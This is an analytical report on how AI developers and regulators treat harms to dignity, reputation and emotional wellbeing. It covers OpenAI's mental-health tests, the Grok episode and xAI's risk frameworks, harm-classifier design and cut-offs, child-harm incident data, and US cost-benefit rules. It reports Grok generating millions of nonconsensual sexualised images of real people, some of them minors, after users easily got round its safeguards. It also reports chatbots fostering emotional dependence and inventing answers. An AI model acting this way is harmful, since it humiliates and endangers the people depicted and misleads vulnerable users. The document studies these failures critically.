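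Even these counts are uncertain, because something so rare is hard to detect. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 693 people correctly and 9,993 incorrectly, so only about one flagged user in 15 would be a real case. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

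The jump from 27% to 92% also overstates the improvement an ordinary user would notice. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was certain to score poorly. The clinicians found smaller improvements, although they compared the new model with a different predecessor. They also agreed with one another on only 71–77% of responses, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random between two options.

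A more basic limit is that all three measures assess the chatbot's answers, not whether users became less distressed or less dependent. Someone could get a good reply every evening, encouraging them to see their friends, and still stay at home talking to ChatGPT.

Still, OpenAI defined a psychological harm, tested for it and changed its product without assigning distress a monetary value. This supports the companies' claim that they can handle such harms outside the frontier frameworks, and it weakens the excuse that these harms are too vague to test.

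### Would a bad score stop a release?

OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the baseline safety tests for future models, but it has not announced a pass mark for either. In February 2026 it said it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These could help detect emotional reliance, which is hard to see in a single reply, but OpenAI would still need to decide what happens when a model fails them.

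OpenAI released the October update although, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model avoided forbidden content on only 70.6% of the difficult prompts about threatening harassment and 79.1% of those about hateful threats. On a test of short factual questions, the share of invented answers rose from 49% to 52% with the update. This is the addendum's closest measure of the risk that ChatGPT will invent a crime, though it tests general knowledge rather than accusations against people.

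OpenAI had good reason to release the update anyway. The model it replaced scored 65.3% on threatening harassment and 27.3% on mental health, so requiring 80% on every test would have kept a worse model in use. A rule against any decline in scores would also have blocked the update, because the extremism score fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. Fixed pass marks make more sense for a new product or feature, where the alternative is not having it.

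The frontier frameworks also constrain companies less than they used to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger thresholds. OpenAI's framework still sets conditions for release, unlike its published mental health tests.

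The index gave Anthropic a B− for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, and gave OpenAI a C and a D+, so it doesn't suggest that the leading companies neglect present harms in favour of distant ones. But the current-harms grade covers topics such as watermarking, user privacy, military use and general safety benchmarks, so it is weak evidence of how companies handle harm to dignity or reputation, or emotional distress.

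### What developers publish

Outsiders can judge only the tests that a company publishes, and it may run others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. It looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and working conditions for data labelers and content moderators. A report received 0 for a topic it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret.

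Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. This comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The researchers included developers' reports regardless of content but found third-party studies by searching for these topics, so third-party studies that ignored the topics were unlikely to enter the sample.

Comparisons among developers avoid this problem. Among selected major providers, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic's low score is a useful check on its broad harm framework, since a company can consider five dimensions of harm internally and publish little about several of them. The scores measure only how much detail a company gave, so a poor test described in full could still score 3.

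None of the seven topics is specifically about emotional dependence, defamation or intimate imagery. The closest is sensitive content, which includes hate speech and targeted violence. On average, developers reported on it more consistently than on any other topic. One person the researchers interviewed said companies focus on toxic content because they worry about "reputational harm" to themselves. That worry gives companies a reason to prevent outputs that would embarrass them, but less reason to protect a private person whose humiliation would never reach the news.

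Difficulty of measurement seems to explain only part of why developers don't report on some harms. One interviewee said that sensitive content gets attention partly because it is easier to measure than the other topics. But energy use and carbon emissions have standard units, and reporting on them still fell from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. Another interviewee said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

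Psychological harm also occurs inside the industry, where moderators may spend their days looking at disturbing material. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (about 8%) covered the working conditions of moderators and data workers. The researchers attribute this partly to a lack of reliable methods. Across all seven topics, average detail fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and recovered to 0.66 in the third, but one quarter is too short to show a trend.

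### The Grok images

Grok is the clearest case of a failure outside the frontier frameworks. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let people make adult content on Grok's website. On X, users increasingly replied to other people's photographs by asking the Grok account to undress the person shown. The account posted the result publicly, where the person and her followers could see it. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to someone else. Users could get round the safeguards with simple requests.

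On 28 December the Grok account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged roughly 12 to 16. Three days later, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post, and it posted about 14 times as many in the nine days after, according to The New York Times. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

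Estimates of how many of Grok's images were sexualised differ mainly because researchers counted different things. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate classified 12,995 of the 20,000 images it sampled as sexualised. The center's count included men, women and children, and treated swimwear as revealing clothing. The New York Times counted only women, using two AI models to sort 525,000 images before its reporters checked a selection by eye.

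Other estimates cover shorter periods or only part of what Grok posted. The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, TechSpot reported. Copyleaks, which detects AI-generated content, tried to count only nonconsensual images and found about one a minute in the stream it was watching on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

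| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
| The New York Times | Total for 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
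| Copyleaks | 31 December | Nonconsensual sexualised images in one stream | About one a minute |

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. With a random sample of 20,000, the margin of error on the larger figure is only about 30,000 images. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. From sampling error alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

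The larger totals do not measure how many people objected. Some users, like Musk, asked for pictures of themselves, and a picture of someone in a swimsuit is not always degrading. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, nevertheless describes all 3 million images as nonconsensual in *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*. The entry, whose text is partly AI-generated, lists psychological harm and harm to rights but no economic harm.

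A count also doesn't show how much worse some images were than others. Indicator reported that Grok added a bikini to a photograph of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, and accepted a request to put a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini.

### What X and xAI did

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all afterwards. It criticised X for making money from the restriction instead of removing the feature. On 14 January, X extended the limits to paying users and stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X also promised to stop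 Grok from generating such images where they were illegal.

The number of such images on X fell quickly. AI Forensics found that the share showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% in the two weeks to 13–14 January. So the company could prevent much of the harm once it tried, without first putting a monetary value on it. But the restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, and AI Forensics could still make sexualised images of people with Grok on 20 January.

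The problem continued in some form for months. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

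X already had a policy against this, and in January it said it continued to have "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. The EU's Digital Services Act also required X to assess such risks, because very large platforms must identify and reduce systemic risks in their services. But *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report covered child sexual abuse material but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because X judged its controls adequate.

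Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in its assessment, either as part of its own service or as a related system. If she is right, X did not assess this harm because of how it defined its service. The Act sets no threshold in deaths or dollars, so the omission cannot be due to a monetary threshold.

The company also had few people to enforce its policies. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

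### xAI's three frameworks

xAI had a frontier framework throughout this period. The *Risk Management Framework* that xAI (2025) published on 20 August concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. It does set pass marks. A model may answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The framework sets no pass mark for sexualised images and does not mention intimate imagery. Its section on operational and societal risks deals mainly with transparency, outside review and information security.

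xAI (2025) dated the next version 30 December, two days after the Grok account's apology and a day before the surge. This version quotes the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 and again omits intimate imagery. xAI wrote it to comply with that law, so the timing probably had nothing to do with events on X.

Both 2025 versions of the framework present Grok's public account as a safety advantage, because xAI can watch how people use it and respond quickly to the kinds of risk the framework covers. The undressing requests were also public, but xAI's staff either were not looking for them or did not act quickly on what they saw. The framework covered weapons and loss of control, and contained no instruction to look for such requests or act on them.

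xAI (2026) issued its framework on 30 June 2026, almost six months after the episode. The framework covers weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It mentions fundamental rights once, among the interests that harm in these four areas might affect, but it still does not mention intimate imagery. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which does mention nonconsensual intimate images, as AI Forensics pointed out in January.

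The June version is also stricter in that it requires systemic risk to be acceptable before public release. It allows xAI to add risks to the four and lists a serious incident as a possible trigger for further evaluation. The Future of Life Institute had found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its deployment decisions, but its evidence ended on 3 June, so it did not consider this version. xAI could now treat intimate imagery as a systemic risk and hold back a model because of it, but the published framework does not commit it to doing so.

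### Three million images and one billion dollars

The size of the Grok episode allows a rough test of whether the monetary threshold kept it out of these frameworks. With the estimate of 3 million images, the average harm needed to reach $1 billion is:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ $333 per image

The New York Times' estimate of 1.8 million images raises this to about $556. Neither figure is outlandish, since an EU court awarded €400 for one unlawful data transfer. At that rate, 3 million images would come to €1.2 billion. Counting victims would be better than counting images, but nobody has published a reliable number. If each victim appeared in ten images on average, there would be 300,000 victims, and the harm to each would have to be valued at about $3,333.

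Yet the episode would not meet SB 53's definition even if each image were counted as $10,000 of harm, because humiliation is not damage to property and sexualised fakes are not on the law's list of conduct. xAI's August framework refers more broadly to "damages", but covers only those from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so putting a price on each image would not have brought the episode under it either.

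The case is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Other companies' frontier frameworks also leave out intimate imagery, but rivals blocked such images under their ordinary content policies, so the omission alone cannot explain the flood of images from one company. Experts on online harassment told The New York Times that the spread on X was unique in its scale and public nature. Anthropic hardly faces the problem because Claude produces text rather than photographs.

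Adding intimate imagery to xAI's framework might not have prevented the flood of images either, because a company that left its policy against nonconsensual nudity largely unenforced could have neglected the framework too. But a binding test before release would have made the failure easy to spot, since a tester could have found it with a single request.

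## How do harm classifiers treat dignity, reputation and distress?

Once millions of people use a model, nobody can read every message or look at every picture, so companies screen them with harm classifiers. These don't measure harm in deaths or dollars, so they might treat humiliation and distress more evenly than frontier frameworks do. That depends on which categories a classifier has, how people labelled its training examples, how high a score must be to trigger action, and how developers combine results across categories.

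### From a written policy to a flag

Classifying harm starts with a policy that defines what counts as harmful. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that tests chatbots' answers for 12 kinds of hazard. The benchmark's defamation policy, for instance, forbids only statements that are verifiably false and likely to damage a living person's reputation.

People then apply the policy to examples, and the classifier learns from their labels. For the classifiers that grade answers in the AILuminate benchmark, three raters judged each example and the majority decided, so an answer that only one rater found abusive was labelled acceptable. Raters also tended to mark truly ambiguous content as benign. Both practices probably matter more for humiliation, which people often disagree about, than for bomb recipes. Some harmful answers take training to recognise, so MLCommons,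 the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, asked a Stanford psychiatry lab to identify harmful answers about suicide that ordinary raters might miss.

AI models now do some of this labelling. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, used a panel of language models to label about 60,000 examples for a new classifier. In a check, the panel agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of users' requests and 83% of the assistant's responses.

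Once trained, the classifier gives new content a score, usually between 0 and 1. Shieldstral, a classifier from the French company Mistral, answers a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?" Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, calculate the score from the raw values that the model gives to the two answers, z(yes) and z(no):

score = e^z(yes) ÷ (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

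If the two values are equal, the score is 0.5, which is Shieldstral's cut-off for flagging content. If the value for "yes" is 2 higher, the score is about 0.88.

A score of this kind measures confidence rather than severity. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence. The score indicates fairly high confidence that the image shows violence, not that the violence is extreme. A classifier can likewise give a mild insult a score of 0.99 and a devastating one in coded language only 0.40.

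### What the categories cover

AILuminate's list has influenced several classifiers. Llama Guard 4, an open classifier from Meta, has 14 categories based on it, according to the model card NVIDIA published. OpenAI's free moderation tool has 13 categories of its own. Microsoft's Foundry service sorts harmful content into four categories and grades each item as safe, low, medium or high.

| | AILuminate | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI moderation | Microsoft's four categories |
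|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Privacy | Yes, mainly security-related | Yes | No | No |
| Degrading content | Partly, under hate and crimes | Partly, under hate and crimes | Yes, as harassment, in text only | Yes, under hate and fairness |
| Self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, three categories | Yes |
| Emotional dependence | No | No | No | No |

A harm category may cover only part of the harm. AILuminate's privacy category concerns sensitive information that could threaten someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address or bank details. An answer that revealed a private person's abortion might humiliate them far more than one that revealed their account number, but it fits this definition less well.

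AILuminate spreads degrading content across several categories. Its hate category covers demeaning people for sensitive personal characteristics but allows demeaning them for their profession, politics or criminal record. Sexual harassment and the nonconsensual sharing of intimate images come under sex-related crimes, and psychological abuse comes under nonviolent crimes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) assembled a definition of harassment from three of Llama Guard 3's categories because neither that model nor MLCommons had a separate one. NVIDIA's Aegis does define harassment, and its definition, reproduced in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), includes humiliating treatment of individuals.

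The harassment category in OpenAI's moderation tool covers harassing language towards any target, but it works only on text. If a developer submits a picture alone, the tool returns a score of 0 for harassment and for sexual content involving minors. It may flag a sexualised fake under its general "sexual" category, which does cover images, but that category is based on whether content is meant to arouse, not on whether it wrongs the person shown.

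Microsoft's levels rank degrading content by severity without using money. Insults, bullying and dehumanisation are generally rated medium, while propaganda that calls for violence against a group is rated high. The level depends on the content itself, so an insult gets the same rating whether one person or a million people read it. Customers choose the level at which flagging starts. Microsoft's documentation describes the "Low" setting as the least restrictive, even though it flags the most content, so customers who relied on that description could choose a stricter or looser filter than they intended.

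A classifier can also lack a separate category for a harm because training data is scarce. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) grouped AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories, partly because some hazards had too few public training examples and partly because others were hard for a classifier to distinguish. It combined defamation with hate, and privacy with intellectual property. A company using the resulting classifier can't set a stricter cut-off for defamation without also setting one for hate.

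Newer classifiers are less limited to fixed lists of harms. An operator can ask Shieldstral any question in plain language, including one about humiliation. Calvi and colleagues tested it on 52 types of harm whose definitions differed from those in its training. It scored 91.3% on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 94.1%. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how developers can rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions. Not screening for humiliation is therefore increasingly a company's choice, although a new category works only if the content contains enough evidence to judge it.

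### The cut-off rule

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake: flagging something harmless (a false alarm) and letting something harmful through (a miss). Suppose that p is the probability that an item is harmful, F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of a miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, while letting it through has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is at least as good when:

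p ≥ F ÷ (F + M)

Whether a company should flag a post with a 30% chance of humiliating a real person depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the cut-off for flagging is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5, so the company should let the post through. If a miss is four times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the company should flag it. In the second case, counting a false alarm as 1, the expected harm is 0.7 from flagging the post and 1.2 from letting it through.

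The rule depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to put a dollar value on humiliation. But somebody has to decide how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one miss. A company that leaves the cut-off at 0.5 for every category treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad in each, even if nobody there has considered the question. If the company thinks failing to flag humiliation is worse than a false alarm, it is underweighting humiliation by its own standard.

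Many teams set the cut-off by how much their reviewers can read. Ovalle and colleagues compared classifiers at the cut-off where each flagged no more than 5% of safe items, and used a single cut-off for all 14 of Iris's categories. This controls the workload but doesn't reflect differences in how bad the harms are.

The rule also assumes that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of harm. Models that reason before giving a verdict often have scores bunched near 0 or 1, which makes the cut-off hard to adjust. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 87.3% of harmful requests when allowed to flag up to 10% of safe ones, but only 46.6% when the limit was 5%. Companies may also need to reset their cut-offs after the classifier is updated, as OpenAI warns users of its moderation tool.

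### Twelve hazards in one grade

Combining categories can hide a weakness in one of them. AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts for each of its 12 hazards, but the overall grade depends on the percentage of all 12,000 answers that break the policy, compared with a reference system's percentage. A chatbot is rated "Good" if its percentage is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's, and "Poor" if it is at least three times as high.

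Suppose the reference system breaks the policy on 1% of prompts in every category. Another chatbot defames someone on 100 of the 1,000 defamation prompts but makes no other mistakes. Its overall violation rate is 100 ÷ 12,000, or 0.83%, so its overall grade is "Good". Its defamation rate is 10%, ten times the reference system's, so its grade for defamation is "Poor". Ghosh and colleagues provide for separate grades by hazard, so a buyer could find the problem, but not from the overall grade alone.

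The same calculation would give a "Good" grade to a chatbot that helped with weapons of mass destruction on 100 prompts and made no other mistakes. A defamatory answer counts as much toward the overall grade as help with a nerve agent, so AILuminate gives defamation far too much weight by a standard based on deaths.

### What the content cannot settle

Whether a statement is defamatory depends on whether it is true. The same sentence, "This man is a convicted sex offender", may be a useful warning about one person and a ruinous lie about another. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) says that judging defamation may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where such hazards matter a great deal. A system that could search court records would do better, but many private people have little written about them, and finding no record of a conviction doesn't prove there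 wasn't one.

Whether an intimate image is a model's own advertisement or a serious violation depends on consent, which the picture usually doesn't show. Severity levels don't solve this problem. Microsoft places fashion modelling and "racy display" at its low level for sexual images, so many of the bikini pictures that users requested from Grok would probably pass a filter set to medium. A company can avoid the question of consent by refusing to undress anyone in a real photograph, which is roughly the rule X eventually adopted. This also blocks people who want such pictures of themselves, but that seems a small loss compared with the harm it prevents to others.

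Distress depends on the person, so a joke about weight may amuse one user and badly hurt another who is recovering from an eating disorder. Dependence is even harder to classify, because every reply may be kind and harmless on its own. MLCommons tests one prompt and one answer at a time, so it excludes hazards that need longer context or repeated interactions.

Classifiers can work across long conversations. Iris considers earlier turns when it scores a message, and its developers found no loss of quality in conversations of up to 128,000 tokens (roughly the length of a long novel). Classifiers can also look for signs of trouble in what the user writes, as OpenAI's moderation tool does with its category for users who say they intend to harm themselves. These tools lack a category for dependence and examples to train it on. OpenAI's mental-health tests, which grade whether replies encourage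 emotional reliance, suggest that developers could write such a category.

### Are these categories less accurate?

The published figures mostly don't show that classifiers are consistently worse at detecting harms to dignity and feelings than other harms. If they were, harms to dignity and feelings would get less protection even if every type of harm had the same cut-off.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports tests on text from September 2024. It scores each category by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier balances missed items against false alarms at every cut-off, with 1 being perfect. Sexual content scored 0.950, violence 0.875, self-harm 0.841, harassment 0.832, advice on illicit acts 0.747, instructions for self-harm 0.673 and harassment with threats 0.637, the lowest. Small differences mean little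 because the measure depends partly on how common each category is in the test, but personal harms as a group do not score lowest.

The figures for Iris, from November 2026, are more recent and easier to compare. They measure how much harmful content Iris detected while flagging no more than 5% of safe items.

| Category | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 86.6% | 95.4% |
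| Hate and harassment | 85.0% | 94.9% |
| Coercive control (grooming) | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| Self-harm | 75.3% | 93.2% |
| Sex crimes | 73.6% | 95.2% |
| Violence | 77.1% | 86.2% |
| Biological weapons | 81.5% | 87.6% |
| Chemical weapons | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 76.6% | 95.8% |

The pooled detection rate for requests is 82.5% in the first five categories and 71.9% in the three weapons categories. For responses, the rates are 93.3% and 90.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Weapons requests may be harder to detect because they resemble ordinary chemistry questions, while harassment is often recognizable from its wording.

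Results for other classifiers are more mixed. The best of Iris's competitors caught 81.2% of harmful privacy requests but only 65.6% of those about chemical weapons. Among harmful responses, the best competitor caught 51.4% of those involving self-harm and 54.7% of those involving grooming, compared with 80.0% for chemical weapons and 53.6% for biological weapons. A company using one of these models might well miss a larger share of responses that cause psychological harm than of responses that help with chemical weapons.

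These tests leave out the hardest cases. Neither OpenAI nor Iris has a separate category for defamation or emotional dependence, so neither reports accuracy on them. The harassment figures measure how well a classifier recognises abusive language, and a classifier that does this well may still miss a polite, false accusation.

### What went wrong for children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) examines reported incidents rather than test prompts. It covers 1,331 incidents involving people under 18, 1,143 of them from the OECD's incident monitor. Two team members coded most incidents independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They gave each incident one main harm to the child, one wider harm to society and one main cause.

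For 112 incidents, the reports didn't say enough to identify the harm to the child. The other 1,219 divide as follows.

| Main harm to the child | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, dignity and social identity | 475 | 39% |
| Psychological | 409 | 34% |
| Autonomy | 135 | 11% |
| Physical and health | 85 | 7% |
| Privacy and identity | 75 | 6% |
| All others | 40 | 3% |

The totals depend on how the team separated physical from psychological harm. It counted 69 cases of self-harm and 66 of deteriorating health as psychological. Moving them all to the physical category would raise that total from 85 to 220, but dignity and psychological harm would still account for 61% of the incidents. By contrast, the team coded a 14-year-old's suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot as physical, because it classified the case by its outcome rather than the distress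 that came before it.

Only one incident had reputational harm as its main harm to the child, but incidents coded under other harms may also have damaged reputations. When classmates share a fake nude of a girl, for example, her reputation may suffer badly, but the team could assign only one code and chose dignity. Agreement between coders was also moderate, at 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for causes. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions.

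Sexualisation and sexual exploitation make up 447 of the 475 dignity cases, and companies already treat sexual images of children as among the worst content. The count shows that sexual harms are common in reports and that existing policies often fail to prevent them, but not that companies give humiliation in general too little weight.

Jiao and colleagues argue that benchmarks would miss much of this harm. For example, a chatbot could pass every test and still be an unsuitable companion for a lonely teenager. The researchers traced 779 incidents (59%) mainly to how people deployed, governed or used the system, 297 (22%) to misuse, and only 196 (15%) to a fault in the model's behaviour.

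The researchers argue this without having run any benchmarks on the systems involved. A classifier might also have helped even where the cause lay outside the model. They blame poor deployment for Snapchat's chatbot discussing adult topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, but a filter that adjusted to the user's age might have stopped it. Better filters might also have stopped some of the nude fakes that the researchers attribute to malicious use.

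Press coverage affects the counts too. Most of the sources are in English, and journalists and courts tend to notice sudden, shocking events. A school where boys have made fake nudes of their classmates is likely to make the news, while a child who gradually stops seeing friends is not. Jiao and colleagues therefore expect their data to undercount dependence and other slow psychological harms. The figures are also counts of reports rather than children, so they can't show how common any harm is.

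### What stricter filters would block

Lowering the cut-off for these harms would catch more of them, but it would also block more lawful speech and useful help. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, Iris flagged 11.6% of safe requests and 5.8% of safe responses at its normal cut-off. Qwen3Guard, an older classifier with two settings, flagged 5.9% of safe requests in its loose mode and 29.3% in its strict mode. Going by its F1 scores, the loose mode caught about 50% of harmful requests and the strict mode about 86%.

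The trade-off looks worse when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a company lets Iris flag 10% of safe requests instead of 5%. The share of harmful requests it detects rises from 78.6% to 88.6%. In a million requests, Iris catches 100 more harmful ones but also flags nearly 50,000 more safe ones, or about 500 false alarms for each additional harmful request caught. The change is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is at least about 500 times as bad as flagging a safe one, which is easy to believe when the request is for help with a bioweapon but not when it is for an insult.

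False-alarm rates in real use may be lower, because the test included safe requests chosen because they looked suspicious. The results combine all categories, so they don't show whether filters for harassment or self-harm wrongly flag safe requests more often than others. A flag also doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal, and OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals rather than as automatic decisions to block.

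Overblocking can itself cause distress. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who is struggling after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. A company that set its filter to the strictest level to protect vulnerable people would block that message. In Microsoft's sexual category, low-severity content includes people describing their own trauma and how they cope with it. A defamation filter that blocked true accusations would also harm victims, who may find being blocked as humiliating as an insult.

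The objection is strongest against blocking, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does with a flag. If a miss has a weight of 4 and wrongly blocking a message has a weight of 1, the cut-off is 0.2. If the company instead answers the message and adds a helpline number, a false alarm might have a weight of only 0.05, and the cut-off falls to about 0.01. The company can then respond to much weaker signs of distress without blocking the message. There are fewer mild responses to defamation, but a chatbot could at least be required to find a reliable source before it accuses a named person of a crime.

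## How do regulators weigh benefits they cannot price?

A company that sets a classifier's cut-off must decide how many false alarms to accept to prevent one miss. Government agencies make a similar choice when a rule has a known cost but would prevent humiliation or distress that nobody has priced. American agencies have a written procedure for such cases, which they have applied to rules on prison rape, toilets for wheelchair users, and drivers who reverse over small children. None of these rules concerns AI, but each required officials to weigh dignity or distress against money.

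### From draft rule to decision

The procedure rests on executive orders, the president's instructions to federal agencies. *Windmills and Holy Grails* (Sinden, 2016) traces them to an order that Ronald Reagan issued in 1981. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still the main one. Reagan's order told agencies to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs, whereas under Clinton's they make a reasoned judgement that the benefits *justify* the costs, including benefits and costs that are hard to quantify. An agency can therefore adopt a rule whose priced benefits are smaller than its costs, if it can explain why.

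For a large rule, an agency goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether the rule needs a full analysis. The main test is an effect on the economy of at least $100 million a year, but a rule also qualifies if it would materially harm jobs, the environment or public health, for example.
2. It estimates the costs and benefits of the rule and its main alternatives, following Circular A-4, a guide from the White House budget office.
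3. It prices the effects it can, counts those it cannot price, and describes those it cannot count.
4. If the unpriced effects could matter, it works out how large they would have to be to change the result.
5. It sends the rule and the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a branch of the budget office that can return them for more work.

Pricing a benefit usually means estimating what people would pay for it. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, explains how this works for the risk of death. If people would pay $90 each to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies call this sum the value of a statistical life. Economists can estimate it partly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, but comparable data on the risk of humiliation are scarce.

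In 2011 Barack Obama issued Executive Order 13563, which allows agencies to consider equity, human dignity, fairness and the distribution of a rule's effects, even when they cannot quantify them. Some commentators worried that officials could now justify almost anything. Posner, in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, gives the example of pollution putting people in hospital, where they undergo undignified procedures. The Environmental Protection Agency once cited the loss of dignity in a slow death as a reason to cut pollution. Posner argues that if every illness counted as an affront to dignity, little of cost-benefit analysis would remain.

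The order does not specify how much weight agencies should give to dignity, so one agency could base its decision on a harm to dignity while another mentioned the same kind of harm in a single sentence.

### What is in force in late 2026

The budget office issued a new version of Circular A-4 in November 2023, the first full revision since 2003. Silverman (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, reports that the new text endorsed pricing clean air, nature and the risk of death, but treated dignity and civil rights as goods that agencies could not price. He calls this incoherent, because people do not buy clean air either and the circular gave no clear reason for the distinction.

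The revision had little time to affect decisions. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 31 January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 text. The older text also tells agencies to describe effects they cannot quantify and to use break-even analysis where those effects are likely to be important, so agencies can still take dignity into account.

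| Document | Treatment of unpriced benefits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12866 (1993) | Agencies must consider them | In force |
| Circular A-4 (2003) | Agencies should describe them and test whether they could change the result | Reinstated in 2025 |
| Executive Order 13563 (2011) | Agencies may consider human dignity, equity and fairness | Apparently still in force |
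| Circular A-4 (2023) | Agencies could not price dignity or civil rights | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Executive Order 14192 (2025) | Limits the cost of new rules without counting any benefits | In force |

OIRA was still applying the $100 million test in July, according to its *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). In November, Speck's *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (2026) argued for exempting tax and benefit rules from the White House's requirements, which would be unnecessary if the requirements had lapsed. The requirements now also extend to independent agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal privacy enforcer. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out how they apply to these agencies.

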